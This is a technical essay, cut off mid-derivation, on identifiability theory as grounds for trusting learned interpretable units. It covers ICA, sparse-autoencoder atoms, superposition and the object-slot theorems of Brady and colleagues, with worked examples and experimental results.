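# Identifiability guarantees as grounds for trusting learned interpretable units in neural networks

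## What an identifiability proof claims

A statistical model is identifiable when perfect fit to unlimited data leaves only one possible value for its hidden quantities, or a set of values that differ only in some stated way, such as the order of the quantities. The idea developed in factor analysis and econometrics around the middle of the twentieth century, and machine-learning researchers have since applied it to neural networks. A trained network turns an image or a sentence into a long list of numbers. To interpret the network, people try to break that list into parts that each have one meaning, called *learned units*. Many ways of dividing the same list may fit the data equally well, in which case a unit's apparent meaning could be an accident of the training run. An identifiability proof rules this out if its assumptions hold.

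### Slots and atoms

Such proofs exist for two kinds of learned unit. One is the *slot*, which is used in computer vision. An autoencoder consists of an encoder network that maps an input to a vector and a decoder network that rebuilds the input from that vector. In an object-centric autoencoder, the designer divides the vector into blocks of equal size, called slots, and hopes that each will learn to describe one object in the scene. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes a scene of $K$ objects with $K$ slots of $M$ numbers each, where the $M$ numbers represent the object's properties. Three objects with five properties each would take fifteen numbers. The network is trained without labels showing which pixels belong to which object.

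The *atom* comes from research on networks that already exist, language models above all. Here the data are activation vectors recorded inside a trained network. A *dictionary* is a set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ in the space of activations, and each direction is an atom. The dictionary rebuilds an activation $x$ as a weighted sum,

$$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n,$$

with most of the weights at zero. The weights are the *code* of that activation, and the atoms with non-zero weights are its *support*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such a dictionary: its encoder computes the code in one pass, its decoder forms the weighted sum, and training rewards accurate rebuilding from few active atoms. An interpreter then collects the inputs that activate a given atom and tries to name what they have in common.

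An SAE usually has many more atoms than the activation space has dimensions. This design is motivated by the *superposition* hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. Its set-up, as written out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), compresses $n$ features $z$ into fewer than $n$ numbers, $x = Wz$, and then estimates the features as $z' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The off-diagonal entries of $W^{\top}W$ measure how much each feature leaks into the readout of the others.

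*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours and two dimensions to illustrate how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Suppose red, green and blue are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that any two have inner product $-\tfrac12$, and $b = 0$. If only red is present, at strength 1, the three readouts are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so the output is exact. If red and green are both present at strength 1, the readouts are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so both colours are recovered at half strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when no colour is present.

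So overlap causes little interference unless features often occur together, in which case the interference is severe. Accordingly, as features become sparser, the trained toy models store more of them in the same dimensions, in nearly perpendicular directions. A feature stored this way is useful only to the extent that its value can be read back, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) frames the main theoretical question, how wide a layer must be, in these terms. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks, so the large dictionaries of SAEs rest on a hypothesis whose good support comes from toy models.

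### The form the theorems share

Theorems about slots and theorems about atoms have the same structure. They start from a *generator*, a function $f$ that turns hidden variables $z$ into observed data, $x = f(z)$. For slots, $x$ is an image, $z$ lists the properties of the objects, and $f$ is whatever process renders a scene into pixels. For atoms, $x$ is an activation vector, $z$ is the code, and $f$ is the weighted sum above. The theorem then restricts the class of learned models and assumes that a model from this class fits unlimited data perfectly. Under these assumptions, every such model recovers the same $z$ up to a *residual symmetry*, a set of transformations that no amount of data can rule out.

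The claims a reader can make about a unit depend on the residual symmetry. In the slot theorem of Brady and colleagues, this symmetry consists of reordering the slots and applying an invertible function to the contents of each one. A slot that satisfies the theorem holds the information about one object and no other, but no single number in the slot has to represent that object's colour or position. The symmetry for atoms is smaller, consisting only of reordering and rescaling, so a claim about a single atom is at least possible.

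Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the textbook definition that a model with parameters $\theta$ is identifiable if the map from $\theta$ to the distribution of the data is one-to-one. They illustrate it with coins. If a coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, unlimited tosses reveal $\theta$. If the coin is replaced by a computer program that draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" when the number is at least zero, the chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. No number of tosses can distinguish the two, so it would be a mistake to interpret an estimate of $\mu$ from such data.

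The definition of identifiability covers the model but not the estimation method. A theorem can hold for a class of networks even if the training algorithm never comes close to the perfect fit the theorem assumes, or if there is far too little data. Identifiability is better thought of as a precondition, because without it even perfect training on unlimited data gives no grounds for interpreting the hidden variables.

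### The linear case, worked

The classic failure is in factor analysis. Let two hidden sources $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard Gaussians, and let the data be a linear mixture $x = Az$ with an invertible matrix $A$. The joint density of the sources is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends on $z$ only through its distance from the origin. Rotation leaves that distance alone. So the rotated pair $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ is again a pair of independent standard Gaussians, and a model that uses it, with the opposite rotation absorbed into $A$, predicts exactly the same data. Any other angle does as well. If $z_1$ were the loudness of a voice and $z_2$ that of a piano, one perfect model would have a unit for the voice and another perfect model would have a unit for an even blend of the two.

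When the sources are non-Gaussian, requiring them to be independent can distinguish the right axes from the wrong ones. For example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the points fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives coordinates that are uncorrelated but not independent, because when $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ reaches its largest value, both sources equal 1 and the other coordinate must be zero.

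Hyvärinen and colleagues prove this in any number of dimensions, for sources with smooth log-densities. In two dimensions the argument is short enough to give whole. Suppose two models fit the same data, one with independent sources $z$ and the other with independent sources $z'$, all of unit variance. Both sets are linear functions of $x$, so each is a linear function of the other, and because both have unit variance and no correlation, that function must be a rotation by some angle $\varphi$, possibly with a flip. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the densities of $z_1$ and $z_2$. The log-density is $\log p_1(z_1) + \log p_2(z_2)$. Since $z'_1$ and $z'_2$ are independent too, it must also split into a function of $z'_1$ plus a function of $z'_2$, and its mixed second derivative in those coordinates has to vanish:

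$$\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi\,\big[(\log p_1)''(z_1) - (\log p_2)''(z_2)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for all } z_1, z_2.$$

This holds if $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi = 0$, in which case the rotation is by a multiple of 90 degrees and can only swap the sources or change their signs. Otherwise the bracket must be zero everywhere. Since $z_1$ and $z_2$ vary freely, both second derivatives must then equal the same constant, so both log-densities are quadratic and both sources are Gaussian. Therefore, if at least one source is not Gaussian, the sources are determined up to order and sign.

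The scale of each source is also undetermined, because doubling a source and halving the matching column of $A$ leaves the data unchanged. Unit variance is a convention for fixing that scale. The general result allows at most one Gaussian source and does not need the smoothness condition that the uniform example violates. It goes back to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. The usual modern reference is Comon's *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994), which defines independent component analysis (ICA) as the search for a linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible.

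ICA is closely related to the dictionary learning done by an SAE. Hyvärinen and colleagues count only two real differences between ICA and a probabilistic version of dictionary learning: the dictionary has more atoms than the data have dimensions, and the model includes noise. The extra atoms matter a good deal because they leave the matrix without an inverse. With three atoms in two dimensions, for example, even knowing the atoms exactly would not determine the code without some limit on how many are active.

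### Why nonlinear generators need extra assumptions

Rendering a scene into pixels is not a linear operation, and one might hope that independence would settle the nonlinear case too. It does not come close. Darmois had the decisive construction in 1952. For any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, define

$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(\text{a fresh } x_2 \text{ falls below the observed } x_2 \mid x_1).$$

Let $x_1$ be height and $x_2$ weight. Then $g$ is a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Within every height group, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the percentile is independent of height, and together the two determine the person's weight. Height and this percentile therefore pass every test for a pair of independent hidden sources. The same is true of weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight, and of any smooth blend of height and weight paired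 with its corresponding percentile. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this outcome absurd, because on independence alone any observed variable could count as one of the hidden ones.

Requiring the sources to be non-Gaussian solves the problem in the linear case but doesn't help here. One can stretch each constructed variable to give it the true source's distribution, and so match the source distributions exactly without having found the sources. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that infinitely many solutions always exist when nothing restricts the mixing function, and constructed families of them. Later work cites the 1999 journal version. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) brought a slight variation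 of the construction to deep learning. Many standard generative networks also have the rotation problem, because they assume Gaussian hidden variables.

These results leave identification possible, but only with some added assumption about the data or the model. Most work on nonlinear ICA makes assumptions about the hidden variables, for instance that they have structure over time or that they are independent given some extra observed variable. Brady and colleagues instead assume that the generator makes each pixel depend on at most one object, and they allow any dependence among the objects. Work on sparse dictionaries assumes a linear generator and few active atoms. A theorem is a reason to trust a learned unit only if its assumptions hold for the images or activations at hand. This cannot always be determined from the data, as in the Gaussian example, where two incompatible accounts agree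 on every observation.

### Agreement between runs, and agreement with the truth

"The representation is identifiable" can mean two things, and the literature has often run them together. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate them. Let $r_\theta$ be the function that maps an input to its learned representation when the network has parameters $\theta$. Consider all the parameter settings that minimise the expected loss on the data distribution, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the residual symmetry, a group of transformations. The representation is *statistically* identifiable up to $\mathcal{H}$, with tolerance $\epsilon$, if for any two optimal settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ gives

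$$\| r_\theta - h \circ r_{\theta'} \| \le \epsilon.$$

It is *structurally* identifiable if there is a particular hidden variable $u$ of the process that produced the data, and every optimal $\theta$ satisfies

$$\| h \circ r_\theta - u \| \le \epsilon$$

for some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$. The norm takes the worst case over inputs, leaving aside sets of probability zero. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the exact versions. The tolerance is there because no one expects two large networks to match perfectly at every input.

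Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If every optimal run lies within $\epsilon$ of the same target, any two of these runs lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other when the symmetries are rotations, and within a larger multiple of $\epsilon$ when the symmetries can stretch distances. The converse is false, as Nelson and colleagues show using ordinary regression, with a true relation that is curved and a model that can only fit straight lines. For example, let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the true relation be $u(x) = x^2$. The best-fitting line is $x - \tfrac16$. Every analyst with unlimited data will find exactly this line, so it is statistically identifiable with $\epsilon = 0$. But the line is only the nearest linear approximation to $u$ and misses it by $\tfrac16$ at both ends, so the structural claim about $u$ is false for any tolerance below $\tfrac16$.

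The same can happen to a learned unit. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent with unit variance, and let the data be the pair $(z_1,\; z_1 + z_2)$. A linear autoencoder with a single hidden unit reconstructs the data best when that unit follows the direction of greatest variance. This direction is unique, and the unit's value along it is proportional to $1.62\,z_1 + z_2$. Training would produce this blend every time, up to sign and scale, so two laboratories would agree on a unit that corresponds to neither source.

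Nelson and colleagues say linear ICA is partly responsible for the confusion between agreement among solutions and recovery of the true sources. Comon's theorem, strictly read, concerns agreement between solutions. But if the data did not arise from mixing independent sources, there may be no independent decomposition for the solutions to agree on, so in practice the theorem is useful only where it also recovers the true sources. A neural network, by contrast, has an optimum whether or not anyone's assumptions about how the data arose are correct.

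Nelson and colleagues then show what assumptions are needed to get from statistical to structural identifiability. Their main theorem concerns an encoder followed by a decoder, where the loss already fixes the combined output and the decoder roughly preserves distances, stretching or shrinking them by a factor of at most $1+L$. Two optimal runs then produce the same outputs through decoders that nearly preserve distances, so their encodings can differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$. Applying ICA to the encodings leaves only the order and sign of the components undetermined, again approximately. This result is statistical and needs few assumptions about the world. The structural result also assumes that the true generator nearly preserves distances, that its hidden variables are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the autoencoder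 reconstructs its input perfectly. The proof is almost the same, with the inverse of the true generator replacing one of the two encoders, so the extra content of the structural result comes entirely from the assumptions about where the data came from.

The bound is loose, since $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$ is already 0.46 at $L = 0.1$. The paper acknowledges that the distance condition is hard to test and tests its consequences instead. For two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch between representations, as a fraction of their overall spread, was 0.219 when only reordering and sign changes were allowed and 0.131 after the best linear map. ICA, which uses no paired examples, reduced it to 0.202. These figures are averages, while the definition concerns the worst case. Even so, the two representations match much better as whole spaces than coordinate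 by coordinate, and interpreting single units requires the coordinates to match.

On the structural side, they trained plain autoencoders on four image collections with known factors and scored, from 0 to 1, how far each learned coordinate encodes only one factor. Adding ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, which was higher than the scores of several purpose-built methods. Nearly all the gain came from the three collections of computer-generated images. On the fourth, photographs of a real robot, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.44.

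### A variable of the world, or a variable the network uses

If the assumptions of a structural theorem hold for a unit, the unit matches a component of $z$ in the assumed generator. The value of this match depends on what $z$ represents. People who interpret units usually want to make one of two claims. The first is that the unit represents a *variable of the world*, for example that a slot holds the state of the cube on the table, or that an atom is active when the text is in French. The second is that the unit represents a *variable the network uses*, meaning that later computation depends on this quantity and changing it would change the output accordingly.

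The world reading is natural for slots because their generator is a claim about how scenes give rise to images, and the reading is as good as that claim. For atoms, the generator describes only how a code produces the activation vector. A theorem about $x = z_1 d_1 + \dots + z_n d_n$ can at most establish that the learned code is the one behind the activations. The label "French text" adds a link from the code to the input that the equation does not contain. The equation also leaves out the later layers, so a dictionary could recover the true code of every activation while the next layer responds to some other combination of directions.

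## How separate rendering makes object slots recoverable

The slot theorem of Brady and colleagues assumes that each object has its own pixels and that the parts of one object share information that separate objects do not. Under these assumptions, an autoencoder of the right size can recover the objects. Brady and colleagues knew of no earlier identifiability proof for object slots. Their argument relies on counting how many numbers a slot can hold.

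### The assumed generator

With $K$ slots of $M$ numbers each, a scene is a point $z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$ in a space of $KM$ dimensions, and its image $f(z)$ has $N$ pixels. Brady and colleagues require $f$ to be a *diffeomorphism*, a differentiable one-to-one map with a differentiable inverse. An image has far more pixels than a scene has properties, so the proofs use a version of this definition that *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) spells out. In this version, $f$ is differentiable, no two scenes give the same image, and the Jacobian of $f$ has rank $KM$ at every scene. The Jacobian is the table of partial derivatives $\partial f_n / \partial z_i$, with one row per pixel and one column per latent number. Rank $KM$ means that every small change to the scene has a proportionate effect on at least one pixel. A cup wholly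 behind a box breaks this condition, since its colour could change without changing the image.

The theorem's only assumption about the distribution of scenes is full support, which means that every combination of object properties must be possible, however rare. The objects may otherwise be correlated in any way. Brady and colleagues mention a coffee cup, which makes a table more likely although the two are separate objects. A method that defined objects by statistical independence would get this case wrong. Full support does exclude strict rules, so the theorem can apply if the cup is usually on the table, but not if it always is. Wiedemer and colleagues relax this assumption, requiring only that the training scenes form a convex set in which each object still takes every value possible for it. In their experiments, the scenes fill a diagonal strip of the latent space, so one object's properties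 strongly constrain the other's.

The first condition on the generator concerns which pixels each object affects. For a scene $z$, let

$$I_k(z) = \left\{\, n : \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}(z) \neq 0 \,\right\}$$

be the set of pixels that respond to a small change in object $k$. The generator is *compositional* if, in every scene, no pixel belongs to the sets of two different objects. One can then reorder the pixels so that the Jacobian falls into $K$ separate blocks. The right order may differ from scene to scene, because objects move, and a pixel that shows part of a red square in one image may show part of a blue circle in the next.

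Compositionality prevents two slots from sharing a pixel, but it allows one slot to contain two objects. Suppose slot 1 describes a cup and a spoon, slot 2 describes a plate and a fork, and all four affect separate pixels. A model that puts the cup with the fork and the plate with the spoon fits the images equally well, and its decoder is also compositional. To rule out such regrouping, the theorem needs a criterion for when two groups of pixels belong to the same object. Statistical dependence can't be the criterion, because the theorem allows dependence between objects.

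Brady and colleagues use matrix rank instead. Let $Jf_S(z)$ be the rows of the Jacobian for a set of pixels $S$. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the scene can alter those pixels. The rows for all of an object's pixels are its *mechanism*, and the rows for some of them are a *sub-mechanism*. Two sub-mechanisms, for pixel groups $S_1$ and $S_2$, are independent if

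$$\operatorname{rank} Jf_{S_1 \cup S_2}(z) = \operatorname{rank} Jf_{S_1}(z) + \operatorname{rank} Jf_{S_2}(z),$$

and dependent if the left side is smaller. The generator is *irreducible* if, in every scene, every division of an object's pixels into two non-empty groups gives dependent sub-mechanisms.

For example, suppose a square has two latent numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and three pixels with the values $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_1 + a_2$. The rows of its Jacobian are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Any one row has rank 1, any two have rank 2, and all three have rank 2. Dividing the pixels into two parts always puts one pixel in one part and two in the other, so the ranks of the parts sum to 3. This exceeds the whole Jacobian's rank of 2, so the square is irreducible. Without the third pixel, each part would have rank 1, the ranks would sum to 2, and the square would split into two objects.

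A generator can fail to be irreducible even if every pixel depends on every latent number. For example, two pixels with the values $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$ both depend on both numbers, but their ranks are again 1 and 1. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) proves an equivalent statement, that a generator is irreducible if no linear change of coordinates within a slot separates the slot's numbers into two groups that affect different pixels. In this example, the new coordinates $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$ each affect a different pixel, so the generator is not irreducible.

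In an ordinary picture, an object's parts are linked largely through its position. When a cup moves, its handle and rim both move, so the handle's pixels contain information about where the rim is. Brady and colleagues relate this to the Gestalt law of common fate, which says that people see things that move together as one object. Shared colour or texture can also link an object's parts. The formal condition is stricter than this intuition because it applies to every division of the pixels. If a radio has a status light one pixel wide, and nothing else in the image responds to the light's brightness, then that pixel has rank 1, the rest of the radio has rank $M-1$, and the radio is reducible even though the light moves with it. Such cases should be rare when an object covers many more pixels than it has properties, and both papers rely on this in their experiments.

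### The theorem and its proof as a count

Theorem 1 can now be stated. Let $f$ be a compositional and irreducible diffeomorphism. Let $\hat g$ be an encoder that is also a diffeomorphism, and let its inverse, the decoder $\hat f$, be compositional. Then for every object $k$ there is exactly one inferred slot $j$, and an invertible smooth function $h_k$, such that

$$\hat z_j = h_k(z_k) \quad \text{for every scene } z.$$

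The residual symmetry consists of the order of the slots and the maps $h_k$. The model has to be invertible and compositional, but only the process that generates the data has to be irreducible.

The proof needs three facts about rank. A slot with $M$ numbers cannot give its pixels a rank above $M$. Ranks add up across objects, because different objects have no latent numbers in common. And a perfect fit preserves the rank of every pixel group. To see why, let $h$ be the map from the true latent numbers $z$ to the inferred ones $\hat z$. The decoder reproduces every image, so $f = \hat f \circ h$, and the chain rule gives

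$$Jf_S(z) = J\hat f_S(\hat z)\, Jh(z)$$

for any pixel group $S$. If $\hat z$ has as many entries as $z$, then $Jh(z)$ is a square invertible matrix, and multiplying by such a matrix leaves the rank unchanged.

A scene contains the square from before and a circle of the same kind, with latent numbers $b_1$ and $b_2$ and pixels $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_1 + b_2$, so it has four latent numbers and six pixels in total. Suppose a model with two slots of two numbers each mixes the objects, so that slot 1 renders the first two pixels of the square and the last pixel of the circle, and slot 2 renders the other three. The ranks are then as follows.

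| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the square | 2 | 1 |
| Part of the circle | 1 | 2 |
| Numbers needed | 3 | 3 |
| Numbers available | 2 | 2 |

Slot 1 would have to use only two numbers to produce $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b_1 + b_2$, three quantities that can all vary separately. This is impossible, and slot 2 has the same problem.

By irreducibility, an object whose pixels are spread over several slots takes up at least $M+1$ numbers in total, while an object that stays whole takes up $M$. If even one of the $K$ objects were split, the objects would together need at least $KM+1$ numbers, but the $K$ slots hold only $KM$. Every object therefore stays in one slot and fills it, so no slot can mix objects.

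This establishes which slot renders which object. Proving the theorem also requires showing that a slot's numbers depend only on the object it renders. Suppose slot 1 renders the square, but its numbers change when only the circle changes. Any change to the numbers in an exactly full slot changes the pixels it renders, so the square's pixels would have to change too. But the true generator is compositional, so changing only the circle leaves the square's pixels the same. The pairing of slots with objects must also be the same in every scene, because it varies continuously with the scene and has only finitely many possible values.

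### Slots with room to spare

Now give each slot three numbers and leave the scene as it was. The table's last row becomes 3 and 3, and the count no longer rules out mixing. A working model is easy to write down:

$$\hat z_1 = (a_1,\; a_2,\; b_1 + b_2), \qquad \hat z_2 = (a_1 + a_2,\; b_1,\; b_2).$$

The decoder copies each number to the matching pixel. It reproduces every image exactly, and each pixel depends on only one slot, but both slots mix the square with the circle. The conclusion of Brady and colleagues' theorem is therefore false in this example. They note that the theorem would no longer hold in its current form if the model had more latent numbers than the scene.

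The argument fails because $h$ no longer preserves rank. The map now goes from four numbers to six, so its Jacobian isn't square and has no inverse. The square's pixels have rank 2 under the true generator but rank 3 under the decoder. These ranks can differ without contradiction because the codes of real scenes fill only a four-dimensional surface within the six-dimensional latent space. If each slot had two numbers instead of three, the difference would be a contradiction, and Brady and colleagues prove the theorem by deriving such a contradiction for a single split object.

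Spare room also allows a simpler failure. Suppose slot 1 contains $(a_1, a_2, b_1)$, slot 2 contains $(b_1, b_2, 0)$, and the decoder ignores the third entry in each. The reconstruction is again perfect, and each slot renders exactly one object, but slot 1 also contains $b_1$, a property of the circle. This failure is possible for any generator, however irreducible, and requires only one spare number.

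The designer of a slot model would thus have to know $M$. Brady and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that nobody knows the true latent dimension in practice. Slots that are too small can't reconstruct the images, so designers tend to make them too large, and most successful object-centric models have more latent dimensions than their scenes require. The theorem also assumes that every object has the same $M$ and every scene the same $K$. A plain ball and a cube that can turn have different numbers of properties, so one slot size is unlikely to be exact for both.

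### A measure of compositionality

Theorem 1 describes the model that one wants but not how to train it. Reconstruction error is a natural measure of invertibility. For the other condition, Brady and colleagues define the *compositional contrast*

$$C(\hat f, \hat z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} \left\| \frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial \hat z_k}(\hat z) \right\| \left\| \frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial \hat z_j}(\hat z) \right\|.$$

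For each pixel and each pair of slots, it multiplies the pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to the other. A pixel with sensitivity 0.5 to slot 1 and 0.2 to slot 2 adds 0.1. A pixel that depends on one slot adds nothing, so the contrast is zero in every scene exactly when the decoder is compositional. Theorem 2 restates the result as a training objective. Under the same assumptions about the world, an encoder and decoder that are differentiable and satisfy

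$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\, \| \hat f(\hat g(x)) - x \|^2 + \lambda\, C\big(\hat f, \hat g(x)\big) \right] = 0$$

for some $\lambda > 0$ recover the slots in the sense of Theorem 1.

The theorem applies only when the objective is exactly zero. Real training stops at a small positive value, and the theorem doesn't bound how mixed the slots can be there. Reaching zero also doesn't rule out the failures caused by spare room, since both of the oversized models above reach it.

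The contrast also has practical drawbacks. It is built from derivatives of the decoder, so minimising it by gradient descent requires second derivatives, which Wiedemer and colleagues call computationally infeasible for larger models. It also depends on the scale of the latents. If a model doubles all its latent values and the decoder compensates, the images stay the same but the contrast falls to a quarter. Brady and colleagues report no trouble from this when they optimised the contrast directly. To compare existing image models, they divided each pixel's sensitivities to the slots by the average across slots, then gave less weight to pixels that hardly respond to any slot, such as black background.

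### Experiments with slots of the right size

The first set of experiments follows the assumptions closely. Brady and colleagues drew latent vectors from a normal distribution, with three numbers per slot, passed each slot through the same small random network to produce 20 outputs, and concatenated the outputs to form the observation. They trained 180 models, covering every combination of 2, 3 or 5 slots, six values of $\lambda$ (including zero) and ten random seeds. Their data are easier than images in one respect, because each slot always controls the same 20 outputs, whereas the theorem allows the set of pixels each slot controls to change from scene to scene.

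To grade the models they devised the *slot identifiability score*. For every pair of a true slot and an inferred slot, they fitted a nonlinear regression that predicts the true slot's contents from the inferred slot's. The quality of each prediction is its $R^2$, the share of variance explained. An algorithm then pairs the slots so that the total $R^2$ is as high as possible, and the average over the pairs is $S_1$. It is high if each object's information is present in one slot. A slot should also contain nothing about other objects, so for each inferred slot they took the best $R^2$ for any true slot other than its partner. The average of these is $S_2$, and the score is

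$$S = S_1 - S_2.$$

The mixed model of the last example shows why the subtraction matters. Let $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ be independent standard normal variables. Slot 1 contains $a_1$ and $a_2$, so it predicts the square perfectly, and slot 2 predicts the circle perfectly. Hence $S_1 = 1$, as it would be for a perfect model. However, slot 1 also contains $b_1 + b_2$, which explains half the variance of each of $b_1$ and $b_2$. Slot 2 likewise explains half the variance of $a_1$ and $a_2$, so $S_2 = 0.5$ and the score is $S_1 - S_2 = 0.5$.

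As Theorem 2 predicts, all the models with both low reconstruction error and low contrast scored high, and models that failed on either one, such as contrast, scored lower. The pattern was similar when the latent numbers were correlated across slots. $S_2$ had to be dropped from that test, because the correlation makes one object help to predict another even in a perfect model. Little is lost by dropping it when the slots are the right size, because a slot of three numbers that fully determines the three properties of its own object has no room for anything else.

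### Experiments with oversized slots

The second set of experiments tests whether the theory is useful for existing architectures, whose slots are usually too large. Brady and colleagues generated 100,000 images with Spriteworld, a program that draws simple coloured shapes. Each image has two to four shapes that vary in size, colour, horizontal position, vertical position and kind of shape. They trained three architectures. Slot Attention has slots that compete for parts of the image. MONet picks out objects one after another. The additive autoencoder decodes each slot separately into a picture and a mask, then adds up the masked pictures. All three had four slots of 16 numbers, or 64 in total, but a scene has at most 20 properties, five for each of four objects. One of the five, the kind of shape, is discrete, so the theorem's smooth generator is an idealisation here.

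None of these three models includes the contrast in its training objective, yet it fell during training in all of them, presumably because of their architectures. The slot identifiability score tended to be higher where reconstruction error and contrast were lower. This is encouraging for the theory, but it is a correlation from three architectures on one simple dataset, and Brady and colleagues call for experiments with more models and more data. The trend also doesn't confirm Theorem 2, because the theorem doesn't cover models of this size.

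The results are less encouraging when the two parts of the score are separated. $S_1$ rose as reconstruction error and contrast fell, so each object's information did tend to gather in one slot. But $S_2$ stayed above zero in all three architectures, even in models with a high $S_1$, which means the slots also contained information about other objects. $S_2$ was only weakly related to reconstruction error and contrast.

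Two ordinary explanations for a positive $S_2$ seem unlikely. The program chose the properties of the objects independently, so correlation between objects can't be the cause. The scoring procedure might also find a lucky pairing of slots that makes even perfect slots seem to leak. To correct for this, Brady and colleagues computed the same quantity on the true slots, which gives a baseline $S_2^{\mathrm{gt}}$, and rescaled both parts of the score:

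$$\hat S_i = \frac{S_i - S_2^{\mathrm{gt}}}{1 - S_2^{\mathrm{gt}}}, \qquad i = 1, 2.$$

It is the corrected value $\hat S_2$ that stayed above zero.

Their explanation is that the slot contains surplus information that the decoder doesn't use, as in the model above where slot 1 contained $(a_1, a_2, b_1)$. This would explain why successful object-centric models divide images into objects accurately even though their slots are too large. The evidence for leakage is fairly direct, but the evidence that the decoder doesn't use the leaked information is circumstantial. A low contrast doesn't prove this, because the mixed model with $\hat z_1 = (a_1, a_2, b_1 + b_2)$ has zero contrast and its decoder uses every number. One could test the explanation by changing a slot only in the directions that predict other objects and checking whether the image stays the same.

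If the explanation is right, different ways of examining a slot can support different conclusions about it. Editing slot 2 may change only the blue square in the decoded image, so one could reasonably conclude that the slot represents the blue square, even though a classifier trained on the same slot may recover the position of the red circle. Scores that count only the best match don't capture this difference. Wiedemer and colleagues report an average $R^2$ of 0.99 over matched slots for Slot Attention with two 16-number slots, on scenes like those it was trained on. This is strong evidence that each slot contains its object, but it doesn't limit how much information about other objects the slot may also contain.

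Brady and colleagues suggest that $S_2$ will fall only if designers also restrict the latent capacity. Restricting it would bring practice closer to the theorem, but designers would need at least a rough idea of how many properties the objects have.

### Where images break the assumptions

Even with slots of the right size, real images violate the theorem's conditions. Brady and colleagues concede several violations, one of which affects all their own sprite images. A renderer normally draws the same picture regardless of the order in which the objects are listed. An image of four different sprites then has 24 latent descriptions, one for each order, so the generator isn't one-to-one and cannot be a diffeomorphism. For the same reason, they had to match slots to objects separately for each image when they computed the score. They expect that the theorem can be adapted to such generators but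 leave the proof to future work.

Occlusion violates compositionality at the edges of objects. Where a cup partly covers a plate, for example, the pixels along the border respond to small movements of both. The theorem doesn't allow for such exceptions, even if these pixels are few. The Spriteworld images contain overlapping shapes, so the trends in those experiments appeared despite this violation. Wiedemer and colleagues excluded images with overlapping objects from their dataset to satisfy the condition.

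Translucent and reflective objects violate compositionality over larger areas. When a table is seen through a tinted glass, every pixel in that region can depend on both objects. The pixels of a reflective metal ball change when nearby objects move. Later theorems allow some interaction of this kind, and the 2023 assumptions are the special case in which objects don't interact at all.

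## Slot theorems for interacting objects, and how real slot models depart from them

The simplest way to let two objects affect the same pixel is to add their contributions. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, prove a slot theorem for generators that work this way. A generator is *additive* if

$$f(z) = f^{(1)}(z_1) + f^{(2)}(z_2) + \dots + f^{(K)}(z_K),$$

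where each $f^{(k)}$ turns the properties of one object into a full-size image. Two lamps shining on one wall are an example, because the brightness of each spot on the wall is the sum of the light from the two lamps. Compositional generators are additive too, provided their second derivatives are continuous, so additivity is the weaker assumption.

### Additive generators

In place of irreducibility, the theorem needs a condition called *sufficient nonlinearity*. Its role is easiest to see with two slots of one number each. Let $v$ be the map from the learned numbers $\hat z$ back to the true ones. A model that fits perfectly satisfies

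$$\hat f(\hat z) = f^{(1)}(v_1(\hat z)) + f^{(2)}(v_2(\hat z)).$$

The learned decoder $\hat f$ is additive as well, so its mixed second derivative in $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ is zero at every pixel. Differentiating the right-hand side gives

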